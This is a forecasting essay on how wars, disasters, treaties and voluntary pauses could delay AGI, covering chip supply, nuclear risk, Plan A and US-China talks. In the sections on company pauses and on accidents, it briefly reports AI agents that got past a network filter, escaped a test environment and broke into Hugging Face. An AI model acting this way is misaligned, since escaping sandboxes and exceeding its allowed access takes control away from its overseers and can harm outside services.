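
In 1941 the German engineer Konrad Zuse finished the Z3, the first working programmable computer. An Allied air raid destroyed it in 1943 (The Register, 2012). Zuse's next machine survived the war but didn't reach its first regular user, a university in Zurich, until 1950.

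British codebreakers needed to compare German messages with the possible output of a cipher machine, so the engineer Tommy Flowers and others built Colossus, an electronic computer that read 5,000 characters a second. According to Randell's *The COLOSSUS*, the British government said nothing about it for 32 years, which kept most other engineers from learning from it.

The American army paid for ENIAC because it needed tables for aiming guns and bombs. Calculating one trajectory took up to 40 hours with a desk calculator and about 30 minutes on the best machine available, according to the American Physical Society. ENIAC was roughly a thousand times faster than electromechanical machines, but its builders unveiled it only in February 1946, after the war had ended. A peacetime customer probably would not have paid for either Colossus or ENIAC so early.

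### What a long war would do to AI

Government money would help AI much less than it helped radar, because AI is already well funded. Before 1940 the federal government paid for very little research outside agriculture. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta now spend as much every five days as the wartime research office spent in five years. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, cost about 0.4% of American GDP in its most expensive year, while the four companies now spend about 2.4%.

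A wartime government could also help AI development by taking wafers from phone makers, overruling local objections to power stations, and making rival companies share their methods. Rivalry can have some of these effects without a war, and *Forecasting Factors That Will Either Hinder Or Accelerate AI Progress* (Gettel, 2026) lists it among the main factors that speed up AI. In a war, though, generals would probably want drones and cyberweapons within months, and only some of that work would bring AGI closer.

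A long war would break up the chip industry's supply chain. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and each machine has more than 100,000 parts from suppliers in several countries. Attacks on power grids could also keep data centres idle. In the spring of 2024, Russian missiles and drones knocked out about 9 GW of Ukraine's generating capacity, roughly half of the previous winter's peak demand. The forum post *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* describes a war that joins the conflicts over Ukraine, Iran and Taiwan. One commenter on the post expects the loss of trade between America and China to do serious damage even before either country attacks the other's grid.

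Chips also wear out. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, processors or their memory failed roughly 220 times in 54 days, a rate of about 9% a year. At that rate, 39% of the chips would still work after ten years without replacements, even if every failure were permanent. The actual share would be higher, because technicians can often get a failed chip working again.

Suppose a world war lasted six years, like the Second World War, and closed most of the world's advanced chip factories, which then took another six years to rebuild. On the assumptions used for Taiwan, a 12-year gap in new chips would delay AGI by 6 to 12 years, depending on whether methods kept improving. The longer delay is more believable because a world war would also take researchers and electricity away from AI research. A conventional world war is one of the few events that could plausibly delay AGI by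 a decade.

### Drones, data centres and helium in 2026

The war with Iran has shown two of these dangers on a small scale. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their attacks, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and an explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, called this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud company. The drones started fires, and the water used to put them out caused further damage.

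In September Amazon said it could not restore access to its Bahrain facilities or to one of its three groups of data centres in the Emirates (The Times of Israel, *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*). Banking apps failed and customers had to move their data abroad. But the direct loss to AI was tiny, because these buildings mainly provided ordinary cloud computing and Amazon had committed $220 billion to infrastructure for 2026 (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

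The attacks did more harm to plans for the region. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reports that OpenAI had agreed to take a fifth of a 5-gigawatt complex in Abu Dhabi but still hadn't signed a lease by September. That one-gigawatt share alone would put at least $50 billion of equipment within range of Iranian drones. Emirati officials have discussed building underground. Microsoft is still going ahead with a 200-megawatt site in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI can look for that capacity elsewhere.

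The war also cut off about a third of the world's helium. Chipmakers use helium to cool wafers and have no practical substitute for it. Ships carrying Qatar's helium couldn't leave the Persian Gulf, and in March Iranian strikes hit the plant that produces it. Qatar expects full repairs to take at least three years, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*. Taiwan looked especially exposed because it bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases, which include helium, from Qatar in 2025 (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). In July, China temporarily banned helium exports.

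Chip production seems to have carried on anyway. Helium prices tripled, but the gas is such a small part of a factory's costs that chipmakers can outbid most other users. American helium exports rose 70%, and by July the United States was the leading supplier to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*, 2026). In November a chemist told Marketplace that she hadn't heard of any plant shutting down (*Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*, 2026). Oxford Economics had expected production to continue when it assessed the supply in April (*Chip sector has enough helium, for now*, 2026). Chipmakers also coped in 2022, when Russia's invasion halted production at two Ukrainian companies that made about half of the world's chip-grade neon.

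A world war would be harder to work around, since America might not be able to ship helium safely across the Pacific. The closest precedent is America's rubber shortage in World War II. The country had effectively no source of its own, and by April 1942 Japan had cut off almost all of its natural rubber. *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* blames the shortage for lower productivity and a weaker military. But American factories raised their output of synthetic rubber from about 8,000 tons in 1941 to more than 700,000 in 1944, so the worst was over in about two years. Losing one essential material is unlikely to delay AGI for much longer than that.

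### Nuclear war

The effect of a nuclear war would depend heavily on its size. One weapon used at sea or on a battlefield would frighten investors and disrupt trade, but the chip industry would survive. A full exchange between the United States and Russia would probably destroy the leading American laboratories, many of the largest data centres, and ASML, which is in a NATO country. Explosions high in the atmosphere could also damage power grids and electronics over a wide area.

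Hunger might kill more people in a nuclear war than the explosions. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues simulated how soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Assuming that countries would stop trading food, they estimated that more than 5 billion people could starve after a war between the United States and Russia, and more than 2 billion after one between India and Pakistan. Researchers disagree about the amount of soot. A group at Los Alamos National Laboratory calculated in 2018 that a regional war would send far less soot into the upper atmosphere, where it can stay for years.

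Textbooks, papers and downloadable models exist on every continent, so the knowledge behind AI would be easy to preserve. Australia could still feed itself in the simulations by Xia and colleagues, but it has no advanced chip factory. Making advanced chips also takes skills that engineers learn on the job, and many of those engineers would be dead.

Estimates of how long recovery would take are mostly guesses. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the strategist Herman Kahn suggested that the American economy would need 10 years to recover if 20 million Americans died, 50 if 80 million died, and 100 if 160 million died. The economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein found a faster recovery in Japan, where the typical bombed city regained its relative size within about 15 years of the Second World War. But those cities could draw on undamaged parts of the country and on American aid.

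Chipmakers took 72 years to get from the first transistor, in 1947, to the first phones with chips made by ASML's most advanced type of machine, in 2019. As another rough estimate, survivors who went twice as fast because they knew what worked would need 36 years, plus the time to restore farming and electricity. A full nuclear war followed by famine would therefore probably delay AGI by several decades. If the climate effects were mild and nobody bombed East Asia, the chip factories there might survive, and the delay could be closer to ten years.

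### How likely are these wars?

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that war between great powers has become much rarer because of trade, democracy and changing attitudes. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller disagreed in *Only the Dead* (2019) and found no long-run decline in how readily countries go to war. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, analysed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. In his statistical model, long quiet periods occurred by chance so often that the present one would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a real change.

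Part of the disagreement comes from counting different wars. From 1815 to 1945, leading European powers fought each other in the Crimean War, three wars between 1859 and 1871, and two world wars, or once every 22 years. The last direct fighting between great powers ended in Korea in 1953. At the old rate, the chance of 73 years without another such war would be

e^(−73/22) ≈ 4%,

so these wars probably have become rarer, perhaps because of nuclear weapons. World wars came only once every 65 years in the same period, and the chance of going 81 years without one would be 29%. That is not surprising enough to show that anything has changed.

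If a world war starts every 65 years on average, the chance of one starting in a given year is about 1.5%. The risk of a war over Taiwan leads to a similar estimate. If there is a 5% chance each year from 2028 that China invades Taiwan, and one invasion in five spreads to South Korea or Japan, the yearly chance of a wider war is 1%.

In a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the chance of nuclear weapons killing at least 10 million people by 2045 at 5%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Those estimates work out to about 0.24% and 0.05% a year. In 2019 the researcher Luisa Rodriguez averaged earlier estimates and got 1.1% a year, but that figure covers nuclear wars of any size.

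| Event | Yearly chance | Before the end of 2029 | Before the end of 2034 | Before the end of 2049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World war | 1% | 3% | 8% | 21% |
| Nuclear war of any size (Rodriguez) | 1.1% | 3% | 9% | 22% |
| Nuclear war with at least 10 million deaths (experts) | 0.24% | 0.7% | 1.9% | 5% |
| The same (superforecasters) | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1% |

The superforecasters' figure of 0.05% a year looks too low. It implies one nuclear catastrophe every 2,000 years on average, yet the world has come close to nuclear war at least once in about 80 years, during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. On the experts' figure, the chance that such a war comes before AGI is about one in twenty if AGI is otherwise due around 2050, and small enough to nearly ignore if it is due in 2029.

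### Would a rival attack to prevent AGI?

None of these rates account for the possibility that the approach of AGI would itself make war more likely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think it would, because a rival that feared falling hopelessly behind might attack while it still had a chance of winning.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict a milder response, in which rivals sabotage a threatening AI project, first with spies and cyberattacks and, if those fail, by bombing data centres. They think the threat of sabotage could deter countries from racing ahead, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters nuclear attack.

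Countries have attacked one another's weapons programmes. Israel bombed nuclear reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. None of the three countries attacked had nuclear weapons. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union first tested one in 1949, but it did not attack the Soviet Union during that time. American officials considered striking China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s, but the United States never did. The leading AI projects are in America and China, which can both now retaliate with nuclear weapons.

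An attacker would also have to be confident that AGI was close, but the best forecasters disagree by decades about when it will arrive. Bombing might not achieve much, because AI compute is spread over many sites and a company can keep copies of a model in many places. Even losing half of all compute would set growth back by less than eight months. Data centres in the Gulf are easier targets, as Iran has demonstrated, because they aren't on the territory of a nuclear power.

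An attack on the American or Chinese mainland to stop AGI seems unlikely, and secret sabotage seems much more plausible. The risk of an attack still deserves some weight, because leaders might see AGI as more decisive than the atomic bomb. If fear of a rival's AGI raised the yearly chance of a major war from 1% to 5% in the last two years before AGI, it would add about eight percentage points to the chance that war comes first. Unlike the other risks of war, which accumulate over time, this one would be just as large whether AGI is expected in 2029 or 2049.

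### Pandemics and solar storms

COVID-19 is good evidence that a pandemic can disrupt the chip industry without slowing AI much. Carmakers cancelled chip orders in early 2020 and then couldn't get enough chips when demand for cars came back. The consulting firm AlixPartners estimated that the shortage cut their 2021 production by 7.7 million vehicles. Yet Nvidia's sales to data centres more than tripled between its 2020 and 2022 financial years, partly because it bought a networking company. OpenAI released GPT-3 a few months into the pandemic, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting protein shapes before the end of 2020. AI researchers could work from home, and most chip factories stayed open.

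Marco Marani and colleagues estimated in 2021 that a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 has about a 2% chance of starting in any year. Another one like it would barely delay AGI, because COVID-19 killed well under 1% of the world's population and most of the dead were past working age. An engineered disease that killed a tenth of all working-age adults could close chip factories and power plants for months, because their operators can't work from home. The buildings and machines would survive, so a delay of a few years seems more likely than a decade unless the disease kept coming back or killed a much larger share of people.

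Severe solar storms threaten power grids rather than chips. A cloud of charged gas from the Sun disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, which drives currents through long power lines and can overheat large transformers. In March 1989 such a storm blacked out Quebec for nine hours. The strongest storm on record, in 1859, predated power grids. In 2012 Pete Riley estimated a 12% chance of another like it within ten years, while in 2019 David Moriña and colleagues put the chance below 2%.

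The insurance market Lloyd's estimated in 2013 that a solar storm as strong as the 1859 Carrington event could leave 20 to 40 million Americans without power for between 16 days and two years. The longest outages would last until damaged transformers were replaced. Data centres with their own gas plants could keep running if the gas supply held, and grid operators with a day's warning can switch off vulnerable equipment. If half of the world's AI compute lost power for a year, AGI would be delayed by at most about a year.

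## Could governments or companies stop it on purpose?

Governments or companies could decide to delay AGI, most likely because they feared that they would lose control of it or that other people would misuse it. That fear would have to outweigh the money and military power AGI could bring. Everyone able to build AGI would have to stop, or the delay would last only until the next developer caught up. Rivals would want to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to restrict research, because better methods would let developers train the same model with less and less compute.

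### A treaty against large training runs

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could kill everyone, published a complete draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to prevent AI far more capable than people, and to stop progress before AGI can automate AI research. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto decisions. The rules depend on how much compute a developer uses:

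| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| New model, 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval, monitoring and approved methods |
| New model, below 10²² FLOP | Allowed |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

These limits are strict. Training Grok 4, the largest known run, took 500 times as much compute as the first row allows, and training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that limit. People could keep using existing models.

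Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored building. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s would be nearly useless for a banned run because it would take two years at full speed to perform 10²⁴ operations, though it could perform 10²² in about a week. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use and informants, and inspectors would track new chips from the factory.

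The treaty would also ban research that makes general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues dislike this ban but think limits on compute would fail without it. If methods kept improving threefold a year, a developer could match Grok 4 within the legal limit less than six years after its release. If the ban slowed improvement to 1.2-fold a year, that would take 34 years. A single discovery could shorten either period by several years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, saved as much compute as two years of ordinary progress.

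Governments would check on researchers through interviews and whistleblowers. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could keep track of most of them. They would find it much harder to know what those people are thinking about, especially since a good idea can be short enough to write on one page.

The draft treaty may already be partly out of date. Scher and colleagues warn that once AI can do much of AI research, governments will have to control how people use existing models as well as how companies train new ones. METR found that AI has roughly doubled the pace of development at Anthropic, which suggests that this shift has begun. A treaty signed now would need more intrusive inspections than the draft does.

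### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a different proposal, *AI 2040*. It describes a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a forecast.

In the scenario, an American president has to decide in 2028 or 2029 whether to let companies automate AI research at full speed, and offers China a deal instead. The two countries first take joint control of the supply of new chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls this easy, because only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories can make them. Next, the two governments find existing chips and move them to licensed data centres, where each side can inspect the other's work. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. Companies would also have to publish how they train their models,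 though customers' conversations would stay private.

From the early 2030s, the two countries raise the permitted level of AI together. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as good as the best human experts, and use that AI to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

Plan A would delay AGI much less than it would delay superintelligence, because AI at the level of top experts already counts as AGI under the definition used here. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037, so AGI would arrive roughly five years late. The draft treaty could delay AGI for decades.

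The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips. If the world has the equivalent of nearly 60 million H100s, the missing 1.5% would equal about 900,000, more than 50 times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3. Together they would need about 1.5 gigawatts, more than the largest data centre in the world. A cheating government would have only its own share of these chips, and would have to scatter them. The group calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to become decisive.

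Its greater concern is that the deal could collapse. Suppose that when a ban on large training runs begins, AGI is a thousandfold gain in effective compute away, which would take just under three years without the ban. If the ban ends after five years and factories have kept tripling the world's compute every year, developers will have 243 times as much hardware and will need only about seven more months. The five-year ban would therefore delay AGI by only 2.7 years.

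Plan A deals with this by making the new computing power easy to destroy. Each country could hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres, or build its own data centres where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives the example of American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Neither government seems likely to agree to that soon. In November President Trump said American companies would not be allowed to build data centres abroad.

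Kokotajlo, who leads the project, now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. One suggestion is to reserve 80% of compute for customers and leave 20% for research. Epoch AI's earlier figures imply that research and training used about two-thirds, so the rule would cut their share to less than a third of its old level. If compute tripled every year, companies would make up the loss in about 13 months, unless governments kept tightening the rule.

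### What companies have done

OpenAI has stopped some of its work twice this year. In August it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it improved security, and it put its largest planned run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in a network filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with their use of tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

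The pause ended on 1 October, after eleven days (AWP's *Nach Hacks*). By then OpenAI had found flaws in almost every service that gave its models limited internet access. It now trains its best models on a stored copy of the web.

This shows that a leading company can stop quickly when its own safety case fails. But OpenAI had a specific fault to fix and could tell when it was fixed. A pause until somebody knows how to control superintelligence has no such end point, and a company that paused alone for years would lose its customers and probably its researchers.

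Several company leaders have asked for a wider slowdown. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging companies and governments to slow the growth of AI's abilities. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed, and News' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026) adds Hassabis. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and to stop pretending they needed permission.

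Sacks had a point, since each company was free to slow down on its own. By METR's measurement, Anthropic was still moving unusually fast in November. But a company that slows down alone mostly lets a competitor take the lead, and an agreement to slow down together may be illegal. According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, claiming that public statements by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

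Public statements are weak evidence of a secret agreement, so the subscribers may well lose. An actual agreement to slow down would carry more legal risk. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that they could agree not to compete on price because such competition endangered public safety. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about AI in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Congress could remove the problem by ordering a slowdown itself, so the lawsuit is mainly an obstacle to a halt that companies arrange among themselves.

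### What governments have done

Trump rejected the companies' appeal the day after Amodei's essay, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson also opposed a moratorium because he expected China to overtake the United States. But Representative Yassamin Ansari wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and other members of Congress are promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). These efforts have not produced a law that would slow the work.

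Trump has been more flexible with China. In September he and Xi agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before the talks, one consultant expected the two sides to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*).

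After meeting Xi again in Shenzhen in November, Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails" because AI "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details about the guardrails or when negotiations would begin. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions. No written statement from the talks includes that promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. On the same trip, Trump promised to oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

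The talks make later agreements easier, because officials will at least know whom to call. But a rule about military decisions doesn't limit training, and a halt would need much closer inspection than either government has accepted.

On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a broader international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The compact would not stop anyone from building AGI, but independent checks could make a later halt easier because inspectors would already have experience and some right of access.

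### Technologies that people have held back

In 1974, Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, because the experiments might create dangerous microbes. Researchers complied until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules in February 1975. American guidelines followed in 1976, and officials relaxed them within a few years as the fears faded. By 1978 the company Genentech had made human insulin in bacteria. The halt lasted about seven months and probably delayed the field by a year or two at most.

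Leading AI researchers have warned about their own field, as leading biologists did about recombinant DNA. But most of the biologists who paused their work in 1974 were at universities and had little money at stake. They also expected to restart soon, as OpenAI did in September.

The ban on cloning people has lasted much longer. After scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, dozens of countries outlawed human reproductive cloning, and thirty years later nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. Chinese scientists have cloned monkeys, so technical barriers probably don't fully explain this. But few people want a clone, and cloning people wouldn't bring a country the wealth or military strength that AGI could, so a country gives up neither by banning it.

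Some countries nearly stopped building nuclear power plants despite their large commercial benefits. After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, American regulators approved no new reactors for more than thirty years. The accident explains only part of this, because utilities had already been cancelling orders over rising costs and weak demand. Construction continued elsewhere, and the world's nuclear electricity still nearly tripled during the 1980s as France, Japan and others finished reactors. Americans could burn coal or gas instead, but a country that gives up AGI has no obvious substitute if its rival goes ahead.

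Arms control is a closer comparison. Scher and colleagues point to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which has 191 members, and to the ban on lasers designed to blind soldiers. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many officials feared in the 1960s. But the treaty let the five existing nuclear powers keep theirs. A halt to AGI would be harder because the two strongest countries would have to give up something they were close to getting.

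Inspection also matters. The Soviet Union joined a 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons but had no inspections, then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop the weapons. An AI data centre is easier to find than a germ laboratory because it may use as much electricity as a city. In this respect AI is more like nuclear weapons, which need large plants to enrich uranium or make plutonium. Unlike a bomb, however, a trained model is a file that anyone can copy.

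### Would an accident change the politics?

Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, considers major safety laws or global cooperation unlikely before a major incident. Plan A similarly relies on a series of frightening events to persuade the American government that it has lost control.

There have already been some smaller tests this year. In July OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and other companies disclosed similar incidents. Companies responded within weeks. OpenAI wrote that better security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The US government moved more slowly. Trump dismissed the danger in September but announced joint guardrails in November, after a string of technology outages, though nobody has shown that AI caused them.

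An accident that killed thousands of people would have a much larger effect, and governments could act quickly. The Trump administration has already pressured Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner. The largest data centres are few and easy to find, so a frightened government could have them switched off while inspectors prepared.

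But an accident might not lead to a long halt. Companies could blame one faulty system and repair it, as OpenAI did. Experts might disagree about whether AI was responsible. If a Chinese model caused the damage, many Americans would want stronger AI of their own for defence. Bessent already argues that American laboratories must keep their lead to counter dangerous Chinese uses, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 similarly led the United States to expand its space programme enormously within a few years.

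The public might also demand a government takeover of the AI companies instead of a pause. One reader of *AI 2040* objected that the scenario never considers this, though a worried electorate might like the idea. A takeover would make stopping easier, because one president could order it, but it would also give that president a reason to continue.

### Competition and the few who would have to agree

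The case against a halt is that whoever stops first would lose ground to rivals. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without worldwide enforcement, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. Kokotajlo thinks a pause by the United States alone would slow China as well, because Chinese developers build on American work. That seems right, but they would still have the American methods that were already public.

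Competition matters less if leaders think AGI is dangerous to the winner too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the American government values winning the race at 100, an agreed tie at 50, losing at 0 and a catastrophe at −1,000. If it expects an 80% chance of winning, racing is worth 80, more than a tie. But if racing adds more than about a 3% risk of catastrophe, the tie becomes the better choice. A country with the same values but only a 40% chance of winning should prefer the tie even if racing adds no risk of catastrophe. This is one reason to think that China might accept a deal and that the country in the lead would be harder to persuade. A deal also requires each government to believe that the other won't cheat.

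The argument that a halt is possible is that few people would have to agree to it. Most leading AI companies are American, nearly all the others are Chinese, and nearly all the chips depend on the chipmaker TSMC and its equipment supplier ASML. Since 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China. 80,000 Hours reports that about 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres, and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new one.

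This persuades me that a halt could work, but it doesn't show that anyone will choose one. The advantage may also fade. Chinese companies are ordering few of the older Nvidia chips they are allowed to buy, partly because China is building its own supply. Better methods will make smaller, easily hidden clusters more useful.

Any deal would also have to last. The two START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for roughly three decades, until the second expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran was in force for little more than two years before the United States left. A deal to halt AGI would be harder to maintain than either, because the reward for leaving would grow as chips and methods improved.

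Kokotajlo and colleagues put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a higher figure for regulation, 30%, but it covers any rules that push transformative AGI past 2043, even by a year. If the chance of a deal is 12%, one deal in three stops short of AGI, and half of those deals last ten years, the chance of a ten-year delay is 2%.

That is a rough guess, and it should depend on when AGI would otherwise arrive. Trump's term ends in January 2029. If AGI would arrive before then, stopping it would require Trump to reverse course almost at once, and even 2% may be too high. If it would arrive around 2050, there will be several more presidents and far more time for an accident, and 10% seems reasonable.
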